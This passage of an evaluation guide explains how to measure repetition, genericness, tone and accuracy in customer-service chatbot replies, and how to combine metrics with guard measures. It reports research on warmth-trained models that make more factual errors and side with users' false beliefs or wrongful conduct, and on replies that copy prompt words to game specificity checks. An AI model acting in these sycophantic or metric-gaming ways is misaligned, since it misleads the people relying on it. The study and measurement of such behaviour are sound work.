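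The correction also assumes that the judge makes the same errors on the new chatbot as on the old one, which is doubtful when the new one has been trained to sound warm. Suppose the judge passes 60% of the new chatbot's bad replies because they are friendly. The new pass rate is then 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.15, or 89.75%. The pass rate has fallen by only two points, even though the chatbot now leaves 15% of customers without an answer instead of 5%. People therefore need to label a fresh sample of replies from each new version, including many with the highest tone scores.

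## Checking repetition and genericness: would the text fit any prompt?

A reply can answer the customer's question and still repeat itself, use the same phrases as thousands of other replies, or say so little about this customer that it would suit almost anybody. A developer has to measure these faults separately because a text can have one without the others. Reply C, which only thanks the customer, would fit any message the shop receives, but it passes the usual test for repetition within a text.

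### Repetition within one reply

That test looks at every sequence of three words and calculates the share that has already occurred in the text:

repetition = 1 − (distinct three-word sequences / all three-word sequences)

For example, "Thank you so much for your order and thank you so much for your patience" has 15 words and therefore 13 three-word sequences. Four of them, from "thank you so" to "much for your", occur twice, which leaves nine distinct ones. Repetition is 1 − 9/13, or 31%.

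In a 300-word reply, the same slip would come to little more than 1%, so the developer should compare only replies of similar length. The test catches loops well, such as the translation that kept repeating "and then, you know", but it can't detect a reply that makes the same point in new words. Reply C thanks the customer twice and says in several ways how pleased the shop is, yet it repeats no three-word sequence.

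### Repetition across many replies

The most widely used measure of variety across replies comes from Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*. They pooled all of a chatbot's replies and calculated

distinct-*n* = number of different *n*-word sequences / total number of words

The three replies "Happy to help!", "Happy to help!" and "Happy to assist!" contain nine words, four of them distinct, so distinct-1 is 4/9, or 0.44. If the third reply were "Which parcel broke?", distinct-1 would be 6/9, or 0.67.

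Li and colleagues divided the number of different words by the total number of words so that long replies would not have an advantage, but the result is biased towards short ones. In Reply A, the plain return instructions, the first sentence has 11 words, all different, so distinct-1 starts at 1.00. It falls to 17/18, or 0.94, after the second sentence and to 31/37, or 0.84, by the end. This happens because words like "the" and "a" recur, even though the reply isn't repetitive. A chatbot that has learned to add an apology and thanks will therefore have a lower distinct-1 even if its wording is as varied as before.

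Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, divide by a different number, the count of different words that we would expect if a program drew every word at random from a vocabulary of *V* words:

adjusted score = different words / ( *V* × [1 − ((*V* − 1)/*V*)^*C*] )

*C* is the total number of words. With the 30,522-word vocabulary they used in one test, the expected count is about 984 for a batch of 1,000 words and about 8,500 for 10,000 words, so the correction hardly matters for small batches and grows with size. In a comparison of ten dialogue systems, the adjusted score correlated slightly better with people's ratings of variety than distinct-1 did (0.70 against 0.67 on one dataset and 0.60 against 0.56 on another), but ten systems are too few to make much of such small differences. Liu and colleagues found that the adjusted score still fell with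 length on Twitter data. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless presents the same formula as the remedy for the bias.

Cutting all the texts to the same length is cruder but easier to trust. *SPA* (2026), which compares ways of rewriting articles as training data, drops every text shorter than 100 words and cuts the rest to exactly 100. The shop's replies are much shorter, so its developer might choose 30 words. She should also compare equal numbers of replies, since a bigger batch repeats more words too. Stock thanks tend to come at the end, where the cut removes them, so she should measure the last 30 words of each reply as well as the first 30.

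Distinct-*n* pools all the replies, so it doesn't show whether any two are nearly the same. Self-BLEU compares pairs of replies from the same chatbot using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, and averages the scores. "We are happy to help you today" and "We are happy to help with that" share five of seven words and four of six two-word sequences, so the two-word version of BLEU is √(5/7 × 4/6), or 0.69. If the batch also includes "Pack the item in any box, please", which shares nothing with either, the average over the three pairs drops to 0.23. The average can be low even when a group of replies is almost identical, so the most similar pairs are worth reading. The calculation also becomes slow for large batches, because 1,000 replies make almost half a million pairs.

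A compression ratio is much faster. Programs like gzip shrink a file by replacing repeated passages with short references to earlier ones, so repetitive text shrinks more. If the shop's replies take up 200 kilobytes and compress to 80, the ratio is 200/80, or 2.5. If a new version's replies compress from 200 kilobytes to 50, the ratio is 4. (Some researchers, including those behind *SPA*, report the ratio so that a lower number means more repetition.)

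*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compared such measures on summaries of 500 news articles. It reports the ordinary ratio and a part-of-speech ratio, which is calculated after a program replaces each word with a tag such as "noun" or "adjective". The table shows some of the results.

| Text | Average words | Compression ratio | Part-of-speech ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original articles, by people | 452 | 2.62 | 5.54 |
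| Reference summaries, by people | 52 | 2.28 | 5.33 |
| GPT-4 summaries | 55 | 2.36 | 5.46 |
| Mistral summaries | 115 | 2.50 | 5.62 |
| StableLM summaries | 133 | 2.72 | 5.94 |

By the ordinary ratio, the journalists' articles look more repetitive than Mistral's summaries, but they are also four times as long, and length raises the ratio. The part-of-speech ratio is better evidence against the models, because Mistral's and StableLM's summaries have higher ratios than the articles despite being much shorter. When the researchers cut all the summaries to the length of the shortest, the models' summaries were also less varied than the human ones by the ordinary ratio and self-BLEU.

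A high part-of-speech ratio means that sentences share a structure even where the words differ. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, give the phrases "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class". They have only the word "a" in common, but both run article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun. A sequence of tags that recurs across a collection of texts is a template. To find templates, Shaib and colleagues tagged every word, counted all sequences of four to eight tags and kept the 100 most common. The template rate is the share of texts that contain at least one:

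template rate = texts with at least one template / all texts

If 150 of the shop's 200 replies contain a template, the rate is 75%. Longer texts are more likely to contain a template, so the researchers also divided the average number of templates per text by the average number of words.

In summaries of film reviews, about 95% of the models' texts contained a template of six tags, compared with 46% of the human-written summaries. Making the models' word choice more random hardly changed this, and OLMo-7B's rate stayed between 96% and 98% at every setting. The larger of two Alpaca models used fewer templates than the smaller one, but the larger Llama models did not. About three quarters of OLMo-7B's templates also occurred in a sample of its original training text, so much of this repetition came before any training for tone. The shop therefore needs to measure its chatbot both before and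 after a change, because a high template rate afterwards doesn't prove that the change caused it.

For routine use, *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* recommends reporting self-BLEU, the two compression ratios and the repetition of four-word sequences across texts, always with the average length. The shop would probably benefit most from a list of the four-word sequences that appear in the most replies. If "I completely understand how" opens a third of all replies, the developer can see from the list what to fix, which she couldn't learn from a compression ratio of 2.9.

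### Words that suddenly become common

A single favourite word barely affects any of these totals. The developer can find it by comparing how often every word occurs before and after a change:

frequency ratio = (uses after / total words after) / (uses before / total words before)

Suppose the old chatbot used "thrilled" 12 times in 100,000 words and the new one uses it 90 times in 120,000. The new rate is 75 per 100,000 words, so the ratio is 75/12, or 6.25. The 175% rise in "goblin" corresponds to a ratio of 2.75. A program can calculate the ratio for every word and list the highest first, so nobody has to guess which words to look for.

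Rare words will fill that list unless the developer excludes them. A word that goes from one use to five has a ratio of 5, which may be pure chance. Ignoring words with fewer than, say, 20 uses in the new batch reduces this problem. A word with no earlier uses has no ratio, which the developer can fix by adding 1 to both counts. Both versions should answer the same prompts, or the list will include words that reflect a change in topic, such as "Christmas" in December. Counting how many replies contain a word, instead of how often it occurs, prevents one looping reply from producing a high ratio by itself.

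Comparing each version only with the previous one can hide a slow rise in repetition or genericness, so the developer should also keep a batch of replies from the original version and compare every new version's replies with them.

### Genericness: how much does the prompt matter?

Chatbots gave dull replies long before anybody trained them for warmth. Li and colleagues trained one on film subtitles, where only 0.45% of sentences contain "I don't know". Yet 32% of what it wrote consisted of "I don't know", "Oh my god" and two longer stock replies. The chatbot picked the most probable reply to each message. A stock reply that is slightly probable after every message is often more probable than any single wording of a reply that fits the message, because the fitting reply can be worded in many ways.

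A relevance check may even favour generic replies. Google researchers found this while building a chatbot called Meena. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes GenericBot, a program that replies "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to every statement. Human judges said that 70% of its replies made sense in context, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a real chatbot.

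The researchers therefore also asked the judges whether each reply that made sense was specific to the conversation. If someone says, "I love tennis," the reply "That's nice" would fit dozens of other conversations, but a remark about Roger Federer would not. None of GenericBot's replies counted as specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's. If sensibleness is the target metric and specificity is the guard, GenericBot fails on the guard.

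People agreed about specificity 66% of the time and about sensibleness 76% of the time, so the specificity check is the less reliable of the two. Its target should also be below 100%, because human replies were specific only about 75% of the time. That figure is calculated from their sensibleness (97%) and the average of their sensibleness and specificity (86%).

Li and colleagues had already proposed a way to measure genericness without human judges. A language model estimates how probable the reply is after its prompt and how probable it is in general, and the score is the difference between the logarithms:

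specificity score = log p(reply given prompt) − log p(reply)

Suppose a stock reply has a probability of 0.01 after this prompt and 0.008 in general. The prompt makes it only 1.25 times as likely, so it scores 0.2, the natural logarithm of 1.25. A specific reply might have a probability of one in a million after the prompt and one in a billion in general. It is far less probable than the stock reply in both cases, but the prompt makes it 1,000 times as likely, so it scores 6.9.

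The shop's developer can estimate the general probability by averaging the reply's probability over a few hundred other customers' messages. Reply A suits anyone whose parcel arrived broken, so it will look generic if she chooses only messages about broken parcels, and specific if she chooses messages about opening hours or gift cards.

The formula also barely penalizes padding. A sentence that suits every prompt adds roughly zero to the score, so Reply B (the same instructions with an apology and thanks) loses almost nothing for its closing thanks. Dividing the score by the number of words exposes the padding. A 12-word reply that scores 6.9 gets 0.58 per word. If the chatbot adds 24 words of stock warmth, the score rises by 0.2 to 7.1, but the score per word falls to 0.20.

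When Li and colleagues used the formula to choose replies, the replies became more varied. On film dialogue, distinct-1 rose from 0.0056 to 0.0184. Asked "How much time do you have here?", the original system answered "I don't know", and the new one answered "Not long enough. Sorry, sir." In a test on Twitter messages, people modestly preferred replies chosen with a related formula, but the researchers had told them to favour specific replies, so the preference doesn't show that the replies were better in other ways.

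The formula has loopholes when used as a target, though. Subtracting log p(reply) penalises ordinary fluent English along with clichés. Li and colleagues found that this led to ungrammatical replies, and they had to limit the penalty to the first few words. Another version of the formula rewards replies from which a model can guess the prompt. *Learning from Perturbations* (2021) points out that a chatbot can score well on this version by copying words from the message it is answering.

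The original formula has the same weakness. "I'm so sorry your order arrived broken, and I'd love to help you return it!" is much more probable after a complaint about a broken order than after a question about gift cards, so it scores as specific even though it doesn't help the customer. The developer needs the relevance check to catch it, but GenericBot shows that the relevance check isn't enough on its own.

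### A swap test for finished replies

Many commercial models don't report the probabilities that the formula requires. A swap test measures almost the same thing without them. The developer shows a model judge one reply and five customer messages in random order, including the one the reply was written for, and asks which message the reply answers. A judge that guesses will be right 20% of the time.

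For the shop, the five messages might be:

- *My order arrived broken. How do I return it?*
- *Do you deliver to Norway?*
- *Can I change my delivery address?*
- *Is the blue mug back in stock?*
- *Why did you charge me twice?*

The judge should match replies A and B to the broken order without difficulty. With Reply C it can only guess.

If we assume that the judge always recognises specific replies and guesses at random on generic ones, we can estimate the share *s* of specific replies from its accuracy:

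accuracy = *s* + 0.2 × (1 − *s*), so *s* = (accuracy − 0.2) / 0.8

Suppose the judge is right about 150 of the old chatbot's 200 replies and 110 of the new one's 200. Its accuracy has dropped from 75% to 55%, and the estimated share of specific replies has dropped from 69% to 44%. With 200 replies, each accuracy figure could be off by six or seven points by chance, so a 20-point drop is convincing but a three-point drop would not be.

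The other four messages determine how hard the test is. If one of them were "My plate came cracked", Reply A would answer it just as well, so a wrong choice by the judge would not show a fault in the reply. Messages on different subjects are best for catching stock replies. If the developer wants to know whether the chatbot responds to details, she can run a harder version with similar messages, such as one from a customer who has already sent a photo of the damage.

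Copying defeats the swap test as easily as it defeats the formula, since the judge can match a reply that contains "your order arrived broken" to its message from that phrase. The developer can hide any phrase copied from the message before the judge reads the reply. The test will then underrate replies that need those words, so the developer should use the same procedure for the old and new chatbots and for human replies.

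A narrow question like this is probably better than asking a model whether a text is bad in general. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) studied what people mean by "slop", a popular word for poor AI-generated text. They used definitions from 19 experts to draw up a list of faults, with separate entries for repetition, templates, low information density and irrelevance. Professional copy-editors then marked these faults in news articles and short answers to search queries. Irrelevance, low information density and unsuitable tone were the best predictors of whether the editors would call a text slop, but factual errors and poor structure mattered more for the short answers.

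GPT-5 and two other models, given the same guide, agreed with the editors about as often as expected by chance. They labelled at most 8% of texts as slop, while the editors labelled about a third. But the editors hardly agreed with each other on that label, so no judge could have matched all of them. When the researchers asked GPT-5 about one fault at a time, it flagged a fault in 80% of the news articles, close to the editors' 82%, but it mostly highlighted different passages. Newer models may do better. Automatic measures of vocabulary and sentence structure did only moderately well, so Shaib and colleagues leave measuring slop as an open problem.

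### How alike are current models?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, suggest that the shop would gain less variety than expected from using several models. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 replies to each prompt from each model. They measured how similar the replies were in meaning, using the cosine between embeddings. Among replies from the same model to the same prompt, average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

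A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues report 0.1 to 0.2 for replies to unrelated prompts, but they now describe that figure as only a guide to the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (September 2026) worked out a fairer comparison from replies that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief. Such pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of the original tests. So the models do repeat ideas, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same prompt.

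Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of the replies, and the next most common image, a sculptor, in 18.4%, with some replies containing several images. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, so the river figure is close to a worst case. The two rewordings of the prompt that worked best told the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery or to avoid the metaphor that most language models would produce. Each reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the replies that could be sorted by idea. But neither clearly increased the number of different ideas, even where the embedding measures rose sharply, so a developer who tracks only embeddings could mistake new wording for new content.

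Neither study shows whether people would be more original. "Time is a river" is an ancient metaphor, and human writers might use it nearly as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human replies for comparison but suspected that a language model had written most of those they received.

### When repetition is right

Some texts ought to be repetitive. Shaib and colleagues found templates in 83% of human-written Cochrane reviews, which summarise medical evidence in a set format, and in 88% of the models' versions. The gap was far wider for film reviews, so a template rate of 85% would be normal for Cochrane reviews but suspicious for film reviews.

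Some of the shop's replies should be repetitive. Its lawyers will want the returns policy in the same words every time, and a warning about a damaged battery should not change for the sake of variety. "I'm good, thanks" is a good answer to "How are you?", and a chatbot that tried to be original there would be odd. A customer who writes once a year never sees the other replies, so repetition across them matters less to her than to someone who uses a chatbot every day.

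The developer can remove approved passages before she calculates repetition or genericness, and check separately that they appear word for word where they should. To set a threshold for the remaining text, she can use the shop staff's replies to the same kinds of messages. She cuts them to the same length as the chatbot's replies and applies the same measures.

Suppose she has 2,000 staff replies, and the most widespread four-word sequence appears in 9% of them. She draws many random batches of 500, and the figure is nearly always between 7% and 12%. If the chatbot's most widespread sequence appears in 31% of a batch of 500, it is far outside the human range, but 11% would give her no reason to object. She can set a threshold for the swap test in the same way. If the judge matches 80% of staff replies to the right message, she can't fairly expect 95% from the chatbot.

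The threshold depends on which staff replies the developer uses. If the staff paste most answers from a file of ready-made texts, their replies set a low standard. Twenty people together will also vary more than any one of them, so the developer should compare the chatbot with individual staff as well as with the whole team. Replies from before the staff had access to AI are the safest choice, because more recent ones may contain the phrases she is trying to detect.

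## Checking appropriateness and accuracy: does the tone suit the person and the facts?

The checks on relevance, repetition and genericness don't test whether a reply is true or whether its tone suits the recipient. A customer might write, "I've had an awful week and only just opened the mug. I have 90 days to return it, right?" The shop allows 30 days. The reply "Yes, you have the full 90 days, and I hope next week is kinder to you!" answers her question, repeats nothing and is specific to her message, but she may miss out on a refund if she relies on it. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether models make more mistakes like this after being trained to sound warm.

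### What warmth training did to five models

The researchers, from the University of Oxford, took 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style without changing its content. They then fine-tuned five models from 2024 on the rewrites: Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o.

To confirm that the models had become warmer, they used a score called SocioT Warmth. GPT-2 estimates how probable a text is after phrases like "My friend said" and after phrases like "The stranger said". The score is the difference between the logarithms:

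warmth = log p(text after a warm phrase) − log p(text after a cold phrase)

Human raters also found the new replies warmer. The score rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the models after two passes.

The test questions all had definite answers, with 500 each on general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on conspiracy theories. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average rise was 7.4 points in a regression that allowed for differences between models and question sets. This is a large increase relative to the original models' error rates, which ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the question set.

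Next, Ibrahim and colleagues added personal remarks to the questions. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 points when they expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. When users stated a false belief, as the customer with the mug does, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

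The study's abstract gives a much larger range, 10 to 30 points, without explaining how it relates to these averages. An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), lists the gap for each model in 18 situations, such as a sad user with or without a false belief. The gaps range from 0.3 to 27.5 points. About a third are 10 points or more, nearly all of them for Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b. The abstract's range therefore seems to describe the worse combinations of model and situation, while 7.4 points is the average for questions without any personal remark. In the university's announcement, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) write "up to 30%", which fits the data better.

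The earlier version also quotes some of the replies. One user asked which war without United States involvement had the most casualties. The warm GPT-4o replied that it was special that the user felt comfortable sharing, named the Second World War, and added that the United States had played a significant role in it.

### Was warmth the cause?

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the training text, so Ibrahim and colleagues had the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and neutral) and trained three of the models on them. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points higher than those of the original models to 13 points lower.

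Reply length did not explain the gap either. The warm models wrote shorter replies, 734 characters on average compared with 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. After the researchers adjusted for length, the average rise was still 7.0 points.

Asking for warmth in the prompt had smaller and less consistent effects than training for it. In the 2025 figures from Ibrahim and colleagues, a warm prompt lowered Qwen-32b's accuracy by about 4 points on plain questions and 9 when the user stated a false belief. Llama-70b's accuracy rose 4 points on plain questions but fell almost 4 when the user was both sad and mistaken. Because the effect varies by model and question, a developer who only edits the prompt still has to test the result.

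*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026) disputes the explanation. It compares warm models with controls trained on the same data, and attributes much of the lost accuracy to the training conversations, which came from the collection Ibrahim and colleagues used. It argues that these conversations differ too much from what the models had learned before, and that the warm rewriting matters less.

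This is hard to reconcile with the cold models, which learned from the same conversations and mostly got no worse. Perhaps the direct style of the cold rewrites improved accuracy enough to hide the damage the data caused. The shop's developer doesn't need to settle the question, because extra mistakes after warmth training are a problem for her customers whichever explanation is right.

The Oxford experiment shows a downside of warmth itself rather than reward gaming, because the models only imitated warm text and nobody rewarded them for a high warmth score. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* comes closer to testing optimisation, because it also used reinforcement learning to make a model more empathetic. Empathy improved, but factual recall and a measure of honesty got worse.

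### Why a general ability test missed the problem

Ibrahim and colleagues also gave the models two standard tests, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The table uses the 2025 figures to compare the test scores with the extra errors in conversation.

| Model | MMLU, before and after | GSM8K, before and after | Extra errors, plain questions | Extra errors, sad user with a false belief |
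|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | 63.8% → 55.2% | 77.1% → 75.2% | 0.3 points | 15.1 points |
| Mistral-Small | 70.5% → 70.5% | 84.9% → 82.2% | 15.1 points | 13.9 points |
| Qwen-32b | 81.7% → 82.9% | 86.3% → 86.4% | 9.7 points | 27.5 points |
| Llama-70b | 83.4% → 83.3% | 89.3% → 88.9% | 4.8 points | 10.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% → 82.2% | 85.9% → 86.7% | 4.1 points | 6.9 points |

A developer who tolerated a drop of three points on either test would have accepted four of the five warm models, including Mistral-Small, whose MMLU score didn't change even though its errors on plain questions rose by 15 points. She would have rejected only Llama-8b, the only one that answered plain questions about as well as before. A test of plain questions would not have revealed Llama-8b's errors with sad and mistaken users.

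An accuracy guard therefore has to use questions like those the chatbot will get. The shop's developer could write 200 questions with definite answers, each in four versions: plain, with a sad remark, with a wrong guess, and with both. A model judge compares each reply with the correct answer from the shop's policies.

If the chatbot gets 10 of the 200 plain questions wrong and 34 of the 200 versions that include a customer's wrong guess, its error rates are 5% and 17%. The 12-point difference estimates how often it gives in to the customer, because questions it gets wrong in both versions cancel out. Ibrahim and colleagues measured sycophancy the same way, but their judge accepted an answer if any part of it was correct. The shop needs a stricter rule, since a customer who reads both "90 days" and "30 days" in one reply still doesn't know how long they have to return the mug.

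### Why users' approval can't serve as the guard

The shop's policies won't answer many of the messages it receives. A customer who asks whether she was right to shout at the courier, for example, wants an opinion. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) gives a good reason not to rely on customers to judge the replies to such messages.

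One study measured how often 11 chatbots approved of what users had done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask if they were in the wrong. The forum had decided against the writer in every case, yet the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. When one writer had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins, GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable", according to The Decoder.

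Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined they had written such a post and read a reply that either approved or disapproved. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an approving or disapproving chatbot. Participants who received approval felt more in the right, by one to two points on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

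Even so, participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher for quality and said they were more likely to use the same adviser again. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so these are differences between two groups' ratings, not direct choices between replies.

The experiments with imagined disputes give clearer evidence than the live chats that people liked bad advice, because the forum had already judged the writer to be wrong. In the live chats, the disapproving chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Some of those users may have been in the right and had good reason to dislike the reply.

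A guard based on thumbs-up clicks or return visits would have favoured the flattering replies, as OpenAI's A/B tests did with GPT-4o, and Arena votes have a similar weakness. When people were told that a reply came from an AI, they trusted it less than advice they believed came from a person, but the reply influenced them about as much.

In one of the experiments, Cheng and colleagues also made some replies sound like a close friend and others like a machine. This difference in tone had no significant effect on how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. A neutral reply that approved of bad behaviour did as much harm as a friendly one. A tone score doesn't measure whether a reply approves of something, so the developer needs a separate question for her model judge, such as "Does the reply approve of what the customer did, and do the facts the customer gives justify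 that?"

### A range of tone for each situation

Telling a chatbot to be accurate can make it cold. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. With an ordinary prompt, they were often sycophantic but rarely cold. A prompt that put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but seven also withheld support the user should have received more often than before. In a smaller test with four models, a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still made two of them colder.

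This suggests setting lower and upper limits on tone that depend on the situation. The developer sorts test messages into groups such as complaints, grief, medical questions, false beliefs and jokes. A message that fits two groups goes into the more serious one. For each group, she collects replies that people consider suitable, scores them for tone, and uses the middle 90% of the scores as the acceptable range. A new reply passes if its score falls within that range, so making a passing reply warmer doesn't improve its result.

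The ranges apply only to the scorer that produced them. A scorer that measures positive wording may give a good letter of condolence a low score because it contains words like "loss" and "sorry", while a model judge asked about warmth may give the same letter a high one.

The table shows how this might work for the shop, with invented figures. The new chatbot is the one trained to sound warm.

| Situation | Share of messages | Acceptable tone score | Old chatbot, in range | New chatbot, in range |
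|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 60% | 0.55–0.85 | 80% | 92% |
| False belief | 20% | 0.45–0.75 | 84% | 86% |
| Joke | 12% | 0.60–0.95 | 70% | 90% |
| Medical question | 6% | 0.40–0.65 | 90% | 72% |
| Grief | 2% | 0.20–0.50 | 88% | 41% |
| All messages | 100% | – | 80% | 88% |

The overall share of suitable replies rises from 80% to 88%, but most grieving customers now get a reply with the wrong tone. They send too few messages to affect the average much. The developer should therefore report the share for the worst group alongside the average. That share is 70% for the old chatbot (jokes) and 41% for the new one (grief). An overly solemn reply to a joke is also a much less serious mistake than a cheerful reply to a widow who wants to close her husband's account.

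A random sample of 500 messages would contain only about ten from grieving customers. It is better to test, say, 100 messages from each group and use each group's share of real traffic only to calculate the average. Even then, the 41% could be off by about ten points. The lowest of several results also tends to be lower than that group's true rate. If 85% of replies were truly in range for all five groups, the lowest result would average about 81% by chance. The developer can check for this by testing a fresh sample from the worst group before she draws conclusions.

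A tone score in range shows only that a reply has about the right amount of warmth. A gentle message to a bereaved customer could still end with a discount code, and a friendly reply could leave a customer's false belief uncorrected. So each group also needs a pass-or-fail question. For a medical question, the judge might check whether the reply sends the customer to a doctor or pharmacist when it should.

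Some test conversations should also be long. Dana Calacci, a researcher at Pennsylvania State University, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people talk to a model (*AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*).

### When people disagree about what is appropriate

Whether a tone is appropriate depends on who is judging. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University argued in a letter to Science that comments on an online forum may be a poor standard for real relationships, where people flatter each other too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that the right standard depends on the role people expect AI to play, and that no single human baseline is perfect. They had chosen outsiders with no stake in the dispute as their baseline because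 many users see AI as neutral. Their participants all lived in the United States, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

This is a serious objection to using one tone range for everyone, but it doesn't affect the accuracy check, because the 30-day deadline for returning a mug doesn't vary by culture. For tone, the people who rate the replies should resemble the customers who will read them. If the shop sells in both Japan and Brazil, it can collect ratings and set ranges separately for each country. Customers can also ask for a more formal or more playful style, as long as the facts stay the same.

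Raters from the same country will still disagree, and an average can hide that disagreement. If five raters find a condolence message too cold and five find it too warm, the average is "about right", although none of them thought so. The developer should instead report how many raters chose each answer, broken down by country or age where each group has enough raters.

She should also report how much of the agreement could be due to chance. Cohen's kappa does this:

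kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. In the Oxford study, two people who judged whether answers were correct agreed on 95.7% of them, with a kappa of 0.92.

Two raters can agree on most items and still have a low kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. For their 2025 version, Cheng and colleagues asked two research assistants whether 388 statements described actions that could do harm. One said yes to 85% of the statements and the other to 97%, and they gave the same answer on 85%. Two people who said yes that often at random would agree on 0.85 × 0.97 + 0.15 × 0.03, or 83%, so kappa is only about 0.12. Both assistants thought most of the statements described actions that could do harm, which is what the researchers needed to know. But their 85%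 agreement is weak evidence that they would agree on a doubtful case.

Cheng and colleagues had a similar problem with their main measure. People could reliably tell open approval from open disapproval, but not silent approval from neutrality, so the researchers based their main results on the clear cases and checked separately that the pattern held when they included the unclear ones.

The shop can do the same with five raters per reply. A reply passes if at least four consider the tone suitable, fails if at least four consider it unsuitable, and is otherwise disputed. Reporting all three shares, such as 70% passed, 10% failed and 20% disputed, is more informative than a single score. If a new version moves replies from disputed to failed, it has got worse even if the share that passes stays the same.

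## Deciding whether a gain counts

After checking relevance, repetition, genericness, appropriateness and accuracy, the shop's developer has half a dozen numbers and must decide whether to replace the old chatbot with the warmer one. She needs a rule for combining the numbers, preferably one she chose before seeing them.

Managers had this problem long before chatbots, and Andrew Grove of the chip maker Intel discussed it in his 1983 book *High Output Management*. A company that watches only its inventory will keep cutting it, and may end up unable to meet a rise in demand. Grove recommended counting shortages as well, so that "both effect and counter-effect are measured", as quoted in *'High Output Management' by Andrew S. Grove* (2016). According to *LEADERSHIP LIBRARY*, another collection of excerpts, he also advised pairing counts of office work with a measure of its quality.

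Without such a pair, a metric can improve because a product has become worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that gave some users very poor results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, both of which Bing's managers wanted to increase. People searched again because their first attempt had failed, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results had become less useful.

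Kohavi and colleagues split the number of searches into parts to find a better measure:

searches per month = users × sessions per user × searches per session

On Bing, a session ends after 30 minutes without activity. Satisfied users come back, so more sessions per user is a good sign. More searches per session usually isn't a good sign, although a fall can also mean that people gave up. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its target, and wanted revenue to rise only if measures like it did not get worse.

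A shop that counted messages per customer would repeat Bing's mistake, because customers who get Reply C (only thanks) have to write again. Bing's solution would not be safe for a chatbot, because the flattering version of GPT-4o also brought more users back the next day.

### Four ways to combine two scores

Suppose a scorer rates relevance from 0 to 1. It gives 0.80 to replies A and B, which contain the return instructions, and 0.35 to C. C scores above 0 because similarity measures usually find some overlap between a question to a shop and the shop's reply. The table combines these invented scores with the tone scores from the first section. The harmonic mean is 2 / (1/tone + 1/relevance), and a reply passes the gate if its relevance is at least 0.70.

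| Reply | Tone | Relevance | Average | Product | Harmonic mean | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.62 | Pass |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 | Pass |
| C | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.52 | Fail |

Every rule ranks B first. But if the model has written only A and C, the average ranks C first, because C scores 0.49 higher than A on tone and only 0.45 lower on relevance. The other three rules rank A first.

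Changing the weights only moves the point at which this happens. C beats A once tone makes up more than about 48% of a weighted average, and it beats even B above 70%.

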